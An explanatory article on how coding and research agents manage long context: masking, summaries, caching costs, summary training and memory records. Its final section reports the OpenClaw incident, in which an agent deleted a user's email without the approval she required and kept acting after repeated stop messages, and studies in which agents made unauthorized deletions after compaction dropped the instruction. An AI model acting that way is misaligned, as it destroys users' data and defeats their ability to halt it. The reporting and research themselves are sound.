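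With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the full history. Qwen3-Coder's runs were 13 percent longer with summaries than with masking, and 15 percent longer than with the full history. Longer runs offset some of the cost savings from shorter prompts.

Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure. An agent that can see ten failed attempts in its transcript may give up, while one that reads a neat account of its progress may carry on. They didn't test this directly, and there are other possible explanations. For example, a summary may leave out a detail that the agent then has to look up again.

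They also asked the summarizing model to criticize the agent's progress, including whether it was stuck in a loop. On 150 tasks, this made runs even longer without improving success. This counts somewhat against their explanation, because an agent that is told it is stuck should be more likely to stop. But the criticism also included new approaches to try, which would take more turns.

Writing the summaries accounted for 7.2 percent of Qwen3-Coder's total cost, or about four cents per task, which is more than the three-cent difference between compaction and masking. For Gemini without thinking, it accounted for less than two cents of the six-cent difference.

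### Combining the methods and moving them to another harness

The JetBrains group also combined the two methods. The combined version masks old outputs from the eleventh turn onward and writes a summary only after 53 turns (N = 43, M = 10), so short runs benefit from masking without needing a summary. The summarizing model receives the original outputs rather than the placeholders.

With Qwen3-Coder on 50 tasks, the combined version cost 7 percent less than masking alone and 11 percent less than summaries alone. Success rose by 2.6 percentage points, or little more than one task. The savings also depended on the delay. With N = 21, the value from the main experiment, the combined version was less cost-efficient.

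Parameters that suit one harness may not suit another. The group tried masking in OpenHands on 50 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Success fell drastically with M = 10, but with M = 58 masking matched compaction on cost and success. OpenHands probably needs the larger window because it keeps failed attempts in the transcript, such as edits with syntax errors, while SWE-agent removes them. Ten turns of OpenHands history can therefore contain much less useful information.

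A developer who had tested only M = 10 in OpenHands might have concluded that masking doesn't work for coding agents. *SWE-Master* (2026) makes a similar argument in general terms, saying that a coding agent that loses file contents and error logs either has to reread the files or invents what they contain. It proposes summarizing at intervals and keeping the recent turns. The JetBrains results don't support the argument against masking as a general rule, although agents do sometimes need what masking removes.

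### Cheap cached tokens can reverse the savings

With a window of ten, masking invalidates part of the cached prompt at every turn from the eleventh onward. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, worked out when a removal pays for itself, assuming that the agent's later actions stay the same:

```
R × c × B  >  (1 - c) × S

B   tokens removed
S   tokens after the removed text
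R   remaining calls to the model
c   price of a cached token, as a share of the full input price
```

The left side is the saving on all later calls, and the right side is the one-time cost of reprocessing the rest of the prompt. Suppose the harness removes 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 tokens after them, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price. Each later call saves the equivalent of 100 full-price tokens, but the removal costs 4,500, so the harness needs 45 more calls to break even. Without a discount (c = 1), the right side is zero and any removal saves money immediately.

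The group, mostly at Huawei, then tested the JetBrains window of ten on 201 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using a simpler harness called mini-SWE-agent. They also tested compaction and batched masking, which masks the oldest ten outputs together once 20 have accumulated. The table shows the change in cost compared with keeping the full history.

| Model | Cached token price | Masking | Batched masking | Summary |
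|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One tenth | +116% | +5% | +22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Full price | −19% | −22% | −14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | One tenth | +87% | +12% | +28% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Full price | −25% | −4% | +3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | One tenth | +76% | −14% | −19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Full price | −24% | −33% | −53% |

Anthropic and OpenAI charge between a fortieth and a tenth of the full price for cached tokens, according to the price lists the group cites. At those prices, masking one output at a time is usually a poor way to save money. A test in SWE-agent gave a similar result. Masking doubled the cost when cached tokens were billed at a tenth of the full price, and reduced it by 29 percent when they were billed at full price.

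This seems to conflict with the JetBrains result for Gemini, where the charges reported by Google's API fell by more than half even though Google also discounts cached tokens. The two studies used different models and harnesses. Yang, Dong and colleagues applied list prices to recorded tokens and assumed that the cache never expired, so keeping the full history could cost more in practice. The JetBrains costs for Qwen3-32B came from a price list with no cache discount, which exaggerates the savings from both methods.

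Changes in the agent's behavior added to the cost. By replaying recorded runs with the same actions, the Huawei group found that lost caching accounted for 90 of the 116 percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B. Most of the rest came from extra work. With masking, the model fetched removed content again about twice per run, and its runs grew by five steps. This is a milder form of the problem that *SWE-Master* describes.

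The two studies largely agree on success rates. Masking changed the success rate by −0.5 points for Qwen3.6-27B and +2.0 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, both well within the range of chance. Summaries reduced it by 7.8 points for Qwen3.8-27B, the only model for which they were the cheapest option at both prices. The Huawei group turned thinking off wherever it could, so its results don't settle the question raised by the Gemini results.

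Masking can also improve success when a run would otherwise exceed the context window. With GLM-4.7-Flash, which took an average of 171 steps per task, the group masked old outputs in batches whenever the formula predicted a saving. Costs fell by 13 percent at the one-tenth price, and success rose by 7.8 points because fewer runs exceeded the window.

### Training agents to write better summaries

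The models in these comparisons were not specially trained to write and use summaries. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) showed that summary quality matters. They kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The agent solved 49.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks with the weakest summarizer, 50.5 percent when it wrote its own summaries and 55.5 percent with the best summarizer.

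They then trained models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. The reward depended only on whether the agent solved the task, and it applied to both the summaries and the actions. With compaction on, success on 200 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 59.8 to 66.4 percent for GLM-4.5-Air and from 50.5 to 56.0 percent for GLM-4.7-Flash. Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, used the method in training GLM-5.2.

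Reinforcement learning without compaction was less useful for agents that later needed compaction. It raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 47.3 to 52.5 percent with compaction off, but the same trained model scored only 48.2 percent with compaction on.

The summaries became longer and more detailed during training, but they became shorter when Li and colleagues left them out of the reward and trained only the actions. The success rate on SWE-bench was then 1.5 to 1.9 points lower than with the full method, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, where GLM-4.7-Flash scored 12.4 percent without summary training and 20.2 percent with it.

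### RECAP: acting as if nothing had been removed

A reward for solving the task gives little information about any one summary, because many later actions also affect the outcome. In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) added a more direct signal, reasoning that after a good summary, the agent should behave as it would have with the full history.

During training, the agent continues from the summary as usual. For every token it writes, the method compares the token's probability given the summary with its probability given the history before compaction:

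```
distortion     =  sum of log [ P(token | summary) / P(token | history) ]
training goal  =  task success - λ × average distortion
```

The average distortion is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The weight λ sets how much the distortion counts.

Suppose the agent has found a bug in `fields.py`, but the summary doesn't mention the file, so the agent searches for the bug again. If we treat the search command as a single token, its probability might be 0.6 given the summary and 0.05 given the history. The log ratio is then log(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5. Training makes the model less likely to write such a summary or to repeat the search after one. The method needs no extra attempts at the task, because it only rescores text the agent has already written.

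Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with a context limit of 32,000 tokens and up to three compactions per task. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified and on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching a large collection of documents. The scores are averages of four runs.

| Training | Context limit | Compaction | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
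| None | 128,000 | No | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| Task success only | 128,000 | No | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| None | 32,000 | Yes | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Task success only | 32,000 | Yes | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| RECAP | 32,000 | Yes | 62.8% | 51.1% |

With a quarter of the context, the untrained model scored 8.5 points lower on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.0 points lower on SWE-bench. RECAP scored 4.6 and 4.3 points higher, respectively, than training on task success alone. It nearly matched the trained model with the larger context on BrowseComp-Plus but was 4.4 points behind on SWE-bench. RECAP also reduced the average number of tool calls from 23.4 to 19.9 on BrowseComp-Plus and from 158.9 to 145.6 on SWE-bench, which suggests that the agent repeated less of its earlier work.

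Both parts of the signal seem necessary. Applying it only to the summaries lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score by 1.5 points and raised the SWE-bench score by 1.1. Applying it only to the actions raised the two scores by 2.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

The SWE-bench gain is less certain than the four runs suggest, because they all tested the same trained model and so don't show how much retraining would change the result. The gain also depended heavily on λ. With λ at 0.03, the value that did best on a separate set of validation tasks, RECAP scored 51.1 percent. With λ at 0.1 or 0.3 it scored about 46 percent, no better than training on task success alone, and with λ at 1.0 it scored 49.8 percent. This uneven pattern could be due as much to differences between training runs as to λ. The BrowseComp-Plus result was steadier, with scores between 60.0 and 62.8 percent for all four values.

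When a task needs several compactions, RECAP can miss information lost in an earlier one. At the second compaction, the history used for comparison already begins with the first summary, so if that summary left out a file's name, the comparison can't reveal the loss. In principle, the signal could also penalize a summary that drops a user's standing instruction, as long as the agent would have followed it with the full history, but neither benchmark tests this.

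## Manus: tool outputs in files, and agents that copy their own history

Manus is a commercial agent that works on its own virtual computer, with a browser, a command line and a file system. Its average task takes about 50 tool calls, far more than the flight agent needed. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025), Yichao Ji, Manus's co-founder and chief scientist, described how the company manages the tool output.

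His post includes no measurements of how much any of the techniques helped, and he calls them patterns that worked for Manus rather than universal truth. In *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, an October 2025 talk, Ji said that users rate each finished session from one to five stars. Manus trusts these ratings more than benchmarks because users disliked some models that scored well on GAIA. Neither the post nor the talk gives any ratings, so outsiders can't check which design choices helped. However, other researchers have tested conditions close to those in one of Ji's warnings, that agents copy the steps in their own transcripts.

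### Why Manus prefers to add to its transcript

Ji thinks the most important single metric for an agent in production is the share of its input that comes from the cache. Manus processes about 100 input tokens for every token it generates. When he wrote the post, Claude Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 if they were cached.

A model's computation for each token depends only on the prompt up to that point. A server can therefore reuse cached results only up to the first token that differs from the earlier prompt. A timestamp at the top of the prompt, precise to the second, would prevent almost all reuse. Some programming languages can cause the same problem by writing a record's fields in a different order each time.

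Ji's rule is to keep the start of the prompt fixed and only ever add to the end. Masking breaks this rule because it replaces text in the middle. In an invented example, the instructions and tool definitions take up 5,000 tokens, and the harness calls the model 50 times. Each step adds 200 tokens of reasoning and tool calls and 1,800 tokens of tool output. The masked version keeps only the latest three outputs. At Ji's prices, the input would cost:

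| Short-term store | Input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full transcript | 2.70 million | $8.10 | $1.09 |
| Masked transcript | 0.75 million | $2.26 | $1.00 |

With caching, masking removes 72 percent of the tokens but lowers the cost by only 8 percent. Each newly masked output comes before the latest three steps, so the server has to process those 6,000 tokens again instead of just the 2,000 new ones.

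Larger discounts on cached tokens further favor keeping the full transcript. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists cached tokens at a twentieth of the full price for Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.1. At those ratios, the masked transcript would cost 33 and 78 percent more than the full one, respectively. Anthropic also charges 25 percent extra to store text in the cache for five minutes, which would make masking slightly more expensive even at the tenfold discount.

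These figures apply only if the agent takes the same steps either way and the cache never expires between steps. They also leave out the drop in model accuracy as prompts grow, which is the main reason to shorten a transcript that still fits in the window.

### Files as the full copy

Manus shortens its prompts by removing content that is stored elsewhere. The harness can drop a web page if it keeps the address, or a document if it keeps the file path. Ji argues that any irreversible compression is risky because nobody can predict which output will matter ten steps later. The flight agent had this problem with flight 482.

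By October, every tool call and result in Manus had a full format and a compact one. An invented example:

```
full      write_file(path="berlin/hotels.txt", content="[3,000 tokens]")
compact   write_file(path="berlin/hotels.txt")
```

The compact format omits whatever the agent can recover from the file system or another outside source. Ji said the harness starts using it when the prompt approaches a threshold, typically between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The harness might then convert the oldest half of the tool calls and leave the rest in full. Beyond the threshold, his team sees repetition, slower responses and lower quality, even in models that accept a million tokens.

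This departs from the rule about only adding text, but it invalidates the cache once per batch rather than at every step. The 50-step agent in the table would finish with a 103,000-token prompt and never reach the threshold.

When converting more calls no longer frees much space, Manus summarizes the transcript. The model fills in a form with fields such as the user's goal, the files it has changed and where it stopped. Ji found this more stable than free text. The form also gives the user's goal a fixed place in every summary, though the model still chooses the wording. Before summarizing, the harness sometimes saves the entire transcript to a log file so the agent can search it later.

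Ji said that almost every action in Manus is reversible in this way, because even a search leaves a query that the agent can run again. But web pages and search results, like air fares, may have changed in the meantime. Manus also instructs the agent to write important findings to files as it works, in case the harness shortens the transcript sooner than expected.

### A to-do list at the end of the prompt

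In complex tasks, the July version of Manus created a file called `todo.md` and rewrote it as it completed each item. Each rewrite put the plan back at the end of the prompt. Ji meant this to keep the agent on its goal, since models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. This also left the cache intact, because the new list went after everything else.

Three months later, Manus had stopped using the file. Ji said that in some logs from the spring, perhaps a third of all actions were updates to the list, which would be 16 or 17 calls in a task of 50. A separate planning agent, which the main agent calls as a tool, now manages the plan. The planner can run on a different model and review the main agent's work.

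Ji said Manus removed the list because it wasted turns and tokens, and that the list still produced good results. Its removal is therefore not evidence that repeating a plan doesn't help. He published no comparison of Manus with and without the list, so its effect on success is unknown. A list can also repeat a mistake. If the agent omits the user's 100-dollar limit from the first plan, each rewrite will omit it too.

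### Restricting tools without removing their definitions

Tool definitions usually sit near the start of the prompt, so adding or removing one invalidates the cache for the whole transcript. Removing a tool also leaves earlier calls to it in the transcript. Ji reports that the model may then call tools with invalid inputs or make up actions.

Manus instead leaves every tool definition in place and restricts which tools the model can choose as it writes. A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token before it produces one. The harness can rule out tokens that would begin the name of an unwanted tool, or it can write the start of the response itself. If the harness begins a tool call with `browser_`, the model has to complete the name of a browser tool. Manus's team gave related tools the same prefix to make this possible. Ji calls the method masking, but it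 is unrelated to masking old tool outputs.

The harness can also require a tool call or prevent one. When a user sends a new message, Manus has to reply before it does anything else. This gives the user some control that doesn't depend on the model's memory, although an immediate reply doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what the user asked.

By October, Manus had only 10 to 20 basic tools. Everything else was a program on its virtual computer, which the agent could run from the command line. This keeps the start of the prompt short and stable, but it makes restrictions by tool name less precise, because harmless and dangerous programs run through the same tool. Ji said users must confirm sensitive operations or take over and perform them manually. He didn't explain how the harness detects such operations.

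Anthropic's tool search loads tool definitions during a task, which takes an extra turn, according to Anthropic's *Manage tool context*. It greatly improved accuracy in Anthropic's tests, which is evidence against a general rule of never loading tools during a task. Part of Ji's objection also doesn't apply here, because a harness that only adds definitions won't leave behind calls to tools that no longer exist.

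### Anthropic's clearing and memory tools

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced two features that work much like parts of Manus. One clears old tool results, which is a form of masking. The other is a memory tool that lets Claude create, read, edit and delete files that outlast the conversation. The developer's program carries out each file operation Claude requests, so the developer decides where the files are stored and how long they last.

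On an internal set of search tasks, clearing alone improved performance by 29 percent over the baseline, and clearing with the memory tool improved it by 39 percent. In a web search test lasting 100 turns, clearing reduced token use by 84 percent and let agents finish work that would otherwise have overrun the context window.

In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or say whether 29 and 39 percent are relative gains or percentage points. If the baseline agent succeeded half the time, the combination would have reached 69.5 percent with a relative gain, or 89 percent with a gain in percentage points. Anthropic also gives no result for the memory tool alone. The 84 percent reduction is in tokens, and costs can fall much less, as in the invented example.

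Newer settings address the conflict with caching by letting developers set a minimum number of tokens to clear. If the API can't clear that many, it clears nothing. Developers can also exempt particular tools from clearing. When the prompt approaches the clearing threshold, Claude receives an automatic warning to save important information to its memory files.

Anthropic gives another reason not to rewrite a transcript. On its newest models, a developer's program that edits earlier turns can invalidate the model's saved reasoning in every later turn. Clearing content on Anthropic's servers avoids this problem. A harness that shortens its own transcript, as Manus's does, could therefore lose saved reasoning as well as cached text.

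The research agent in He's walkthrough compared eight species in its final answer, but relied only on its notes for the first four. The harness had cleared the documents on those species, and the agent didn't reopen them. The notes stayed in the prompt because they were part of the agent's own tool calls. The log lists seven documents as cleared, but the final prompt was so long that it must still have contained about four.

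### Twenty résumés

A harness that keeps an agent's full history also gives the model a long series of examples to copy. Ji writes that when Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it often "falls into a rhythm" and repeats similar actions because they are already in the transcript. He says this can lead to drift, overgeneralization and sometimes invented information.

Suppose the first six applicants lack a required license, and the agent rejects each one after reading only the first page. The seventh lists the license on page two. No instruction limits the agent to page one, but the transcript now contains six examples of it stopping there. The model may follow these examples as it would follow demonstrations in a prompt, even though nobody selected or checked them for that purpose.

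Manus counters this copying by slightly varying the templates, wording and order in the transcript. The harness must not change a variation after writing it, because that would break the cache. Ji doesn't report how much the variation helps. Manus can also divide a batch among separate agents, each of which returns its results in a fixed form. If each agent handled one résumé, it would have no earlier reviews to copy.

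The company found a clearer case of imitation in its compact format. Ji explained that the harness leaves recent tool calls in full partly to give the model good examples of how to use the tools. Otherwise, the model may copy the shortened calls and leave out necessary fields. An agent that copied the compact call above would try to write a file with no content.

Ji also advises developers to leave failed actions in the transcript, arguing that a model is less likely to repeat an action if it can see both the action and the resulting error message. SWE-agent's developers instead deleted badly formatted responses once the model had corrected itself. Both choices make sense if models imitate their transcripts. The model can learn from an error message what went wrong, while a malformed response may mainly serve as a bad example of formatting. A poor action that produces no error, such as stopping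 at page one, is a greater danger.

### Four bad moves in a maze

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, tested how such actions affect an agent. They placed an agent in a maze and gave it a history of four moves. In one version, the moves led directly to its current position. In the other, it had gone right, left, right and left, wasting all four. The position, the goal and the available moves were the same in both versions. They ran 64 episodes of up to 60 steps.

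The bad opening worsened exploration under every method of managing the transcript. With a sliding window of the latest six steps, the agent scored only 3.1. The four original moves soon left the window, but by then the agent had made similar moves of its own, which kept the pattern going. With periodic clearing, the agent scored 32.8. In this method, the harness lets the history grow to 12 steps and then deletes all but the latest one.

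The researchers then compared the methods in eight environments, including ALFWorld, WebShop and several games. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Full history | Latest six steps | Periodic clearing | Clearing with summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Every model had its lowest average with the full history. Periodic clearing did better than the six-step window, though by only 0.6 points for Llama. Adding summaries didn't improve the results further, so for these tasks, removing the old steps seems to have mattered more than preserving their content.

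Periodic clearing also works well with caching, because between clearings the harness only adds text, and with it the server processed prompts two to seven times faster than with the sliding window. Masking old outputs might do less to prevent imitation, because the agent copies its own actions, which masking leaves in the transcript.

GPT-4o-mini was an exception on ALFWorld and WebShop, where it did best with its full history (62.0 on ALFWorld, compared with 54.5 for periodic clearing, and 45.5 on WebShop, compared with 39.8). Wan and colleagues also tuned each method and found that the best settings varied between environments. All three models are small or old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents.

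In another test, a specialized research agent attempted each of 128 difficult web search questions twice. When the harness kept only a summary and the current tool output, the agent answered before its step limit in 64 percent of attempts, and 37 percent of those answers were correct. With periodic clearing and no summary, it answered before the limit in 29 percent of attempts, and 56 percent of those answers were correct. The researchers suspect that the agent trusted errors in the summaries. Keeping six recent steps alongside the summary removed most of the difference.

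The group also examined attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. As the transcript grew, the model gave more weight to its own earlier responses, especially to tokens at about the same position as the one it was writing, and less to its instructions. This is what one would expect if the model were copying itself, but the researchers don't claim it proves that copying caused the lower scores.

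Models show a similar tendency in ordinary conversations. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), GPT-4o rated how strongly models' final answers followed their previous ones. Most final answers followed the previous ones closely, and the ratings did not differ significantly between good and bad earlier responses.

### Stored runs as demonstrations

Some agents also save a record of each finished task, pairing the request with what the agent did. For a new request, the harness finds the records with the most similar requests and adds them to the prompt as demonstrations. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested what happens when these records contain mistakes.

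The researchers used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini:

| Agent | Task | New tasks | Starting records | Records shown per task |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EHRAgent | Write code to answer questions about patient records | 2,392 | 100 | 4 |
| AgentDriver | Predict the path a car should take over three seconds | 2,000 | 180 | 1 |
| CIC-IoT Agent | Identify the type of attack in network traffic | 1,200 | 100 | 3 |

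They compared four rules for adding records. The first added nothing, and the second added every run. Under the third, a language model judged which runs to keep, except in EHRAgent, which kept every run it considered finished. The fourth, strict rule stood in for a careful human reviewer. It kept only runs that matched the correct answer or, for AgentDriver, came close enough to the correct path.

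| Rule for adding runs | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Model's judgment | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Check against correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding everything made the first two agents worse than they were with their starting records. With this many tasks, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about two points for EHRAgent, three for AgentDriver and four for the CIC-IoT Agent, so the differences for the CIC-IoT Agent are too small to support a conclusion. Chance may produce somewhat larger gaps than these, because an early mistake can affect every task that retrieves it.

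Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new request resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar requests usually have similar correct answers. The researchers also plotted running averages, and two averages that both rise as the memory grows will appear related.

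A second test provides better evidence. The researchers kept the same retrieved AgentDriver records but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately under every storage rule. When the agent stored everything or relied on the model's judgment, it fell further behind the corrected version over time. Mistakes in old runs led to mistakes in new ones, which the harness then stored as further examples. In a separate test, the researchers added random errors to the starting records, and performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks even though the agent added no new records.

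An agent that retrieves the same faulty run each time could become consistently wrong. The researchers report average success, not pass^k, so their results don't show whether this happened.

### Deleting records

Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deleting records. One rule removed records that the agent had rarely retrieved, which meant no retrievals in the last 200 tasks for EHRAgent and at most one in the last 300 for the other two agents. Another removed records that the agent had retrieved at least about five times if poor results tended to follow. For EHRAgent, that meant an average success rate below 70 percent.

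The table gives the success rate under the strict rule, with the final number of records in parentheses.

| Deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Rarely used | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Both rules | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

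The agents could lose most of their records with little effect on success. Deleting records with poor results helped EHRAgent by almost four points and may have helped the CIC-IoT Agent. The paper's formula for the combined rule would delete only records that fail both tests. But the combined rule left the fewest records, so the harness probably deleted any record that failed either test.

Deleting records with poor results requires a reliable way to judge those results. Deleting the records whose results a language model judged to be poor reduced the CIC-IoT Agent's success rate from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, because the model lacked the task knowledge to distinguish useful examples from harmful ones.

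### When an agent's own runs help

Under the strict rule, agents can learn from their own runs. The rule raised EHRAgent's success rate by 22 points and AgentDriver's by 10, and both agents kept improving as they completed more tasks. They used the same model and retrieval method as the agents that stored every run, but in this experiment their runs were checked against an answer key before becoming examples. The ReAct study used a similar filter, training smaller models only on runs with correct answers.

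Correct answers explain only part of the improvement, because EHRAgent's success also rose from 16.9 to 31.4 percent when it stored every run it considered finished. It kept about 1,780 new runs but can have answered at most about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the stored runs had wrong answers. A run with a wrong answer may still contain working database code, much as an ALFWorld example can show the right commands for a different goal.

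Using its own runs as examples, after a language model had approved them, did not improve AgentDriver's performance and probably lowered it slightly. Its starting records contained correct paths from a driving dataset, so its own approximate paths were often worse examples than the ones they replaced. Whether self-generated examples help seems to depend on what they replace and on how carefully someone checks them.

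Within a single task, a transcript that only grows resembles the rule of storing everything and deleting nothing. A coding agent can run tests to find out which of its earlier steps worked, but an agent reviewing résumés has no correct answers to check against, so its seventh review may imitate the first six whether or not they were good.

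## The OpenClaw inbox deletion and experiments on lost instructions

In February 2026, an agent began deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, even though she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue said that compaction had removed her instruction from the agent's prompt. Three studies from the same year tested how often summaries lose a user's instructions and what agents do afterwards.

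### What happened to the inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through chat apps. Yue ran it on a Mac mini. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had used it on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble.

Yue then tried the agent on her real inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, it was already archiving old mail from some of her other accounts. She asked it to check this inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to."

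The agent started deleting instead. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced Yue's posts on his blog, describes her screenshot of the chat. A comment in one of the agent's commands described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything from before February 15 that wasn't on its keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

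When Yue questioned it afterwards, the agent wrote that it had violated her instruction. It also said it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory requiring it to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting.

Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it tried to delete them. In early March, a speaker at a technology conference in Barcelona said the agent had deleted the "entire inbox", according to Ahmed's Fortune column *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026). By then, Yue's post had close to 10 million views.

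### Why compaction is only part of the explanation

Yue wrote that her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. This is plausible, but it rests on her own account, because the screenshot shows commands and messages but not the summary that compaction produced. She had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and said she might have missed something.

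If she is right about compaction, her weeks of success with the test inbox were weak evidence of how the agent would handle the real one. The test inbox was too small to fill the context window, so no amount of testing on it would have revealed the problem.

A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop. She sent those messages after the summary was written, so the summary couldn't have removed them. Either they didn't reach the model in time, or the model received them and continued anyway.

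*Command queue*, a page in OpenClaw's current documentation, shows how a message can arrive late. By default, the harness holds a message sent during a run until the tools already running have finished, then passes it to the model just before the model's next decision. If the run can't accept new messages, they wait until it ends. The February version may have worked differently. The agent kept issuing new commands, so one slow command can't be the whole explanation.

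The harness can also stop a run itself when the user sends certain phrases. Within about two days of Yue's post, version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw (2026) added several, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and began accepting punctuation after them, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The release note doesn't mention Yue, but the wording matches her messages so closely that the change was probably a response. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also includes "stop don't do anything", so three of her four messages would now end the run. The message must contain only the phrase. "Please don't delete any more" isn't on the list, so it would go to the model as ordinary text.

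### The inbox task, repeated 100 times

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the task with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and the user asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told to. Once the transcript passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary, using OpenClaw's summarizing prompt. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "Keep going," that did not authorize it to delete anything.

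| Stage | Sessions with unauthorized deletions |
|---|---:|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted mail in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it. Losing the instruction therefore made unauthorized deletion much more likely, though the agent still waited in 47 of the 75 sessions without it.

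In one session that the researchers reproduce, the summary also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam email, and the agent then deleted ten messages. This may be why restating the instruction didn't prevent every deletion, since the agent then had a summary describing one task and a user message limiting it to another. Something similar could have happened to Yue's agent, which was already clearing old mail from other accounts when she asked for suggestions.

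The percentages are less certain than 100 sessions would suggest. The sessions came from 20 random seeds, each combined with five follow-up messages, so there were probably only 20 different summaries, five of which kept the instruction. No agents continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so the zero in the table covers only the earlier part of the task.

### How often summaries keep a rule

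In a larger experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 standing instructions into existing transcripts, such as an instruction to draft emails but let the user send them. The transcripts, each about 100,000 tokens long, were tool-using agent runs, web research runs and ChatGPT conversations. Each instruction went into the first user message of 50 transcripts of each type, which gave 750 tests per type.

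GPT-5.4 judged whether the shortened version still stated the instruction. A person labeled 50 examples without seeing GPT-5.4's judgments and agreed with it on all 50. The table gives the percentage of instructions that were kept.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which keeps selected words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
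| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

Wang and colleagues report that 17 percent survived on average. That figure equals the simple average of all 24 results, including those from two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. Summaries by the three open-weight models (Gemma, Qwen3 and gpt-oss) kept 9 percent on average across their four rows of the table. Those by GPT-5.4-mini kept 50 percent, even though its transcripts were more than twice as long.

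OpenClaw's prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences, while Anthropic's is a more general request for anything helpful. The section helped in the tool-use and research transcripts but not in the chat transcripts. The chat transcripts are somewhat artificial because each joins about 128 separate conversations, so an instruction from the first may look out of date by the time the model writes the summary. Most of the research transcripts were single unbroken runs, but gpt-oss-120b still lost about 80 percent of the instructions in them with OpenClaw's prompt.

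Users can make an instruction a little more likely to survive by calling it important. In tool-use transcripts, this raised the survival rate from 24 to 38 percent with gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt. Repeating the instruction also helped, but the benefit leveled off by about 30 repetitions.

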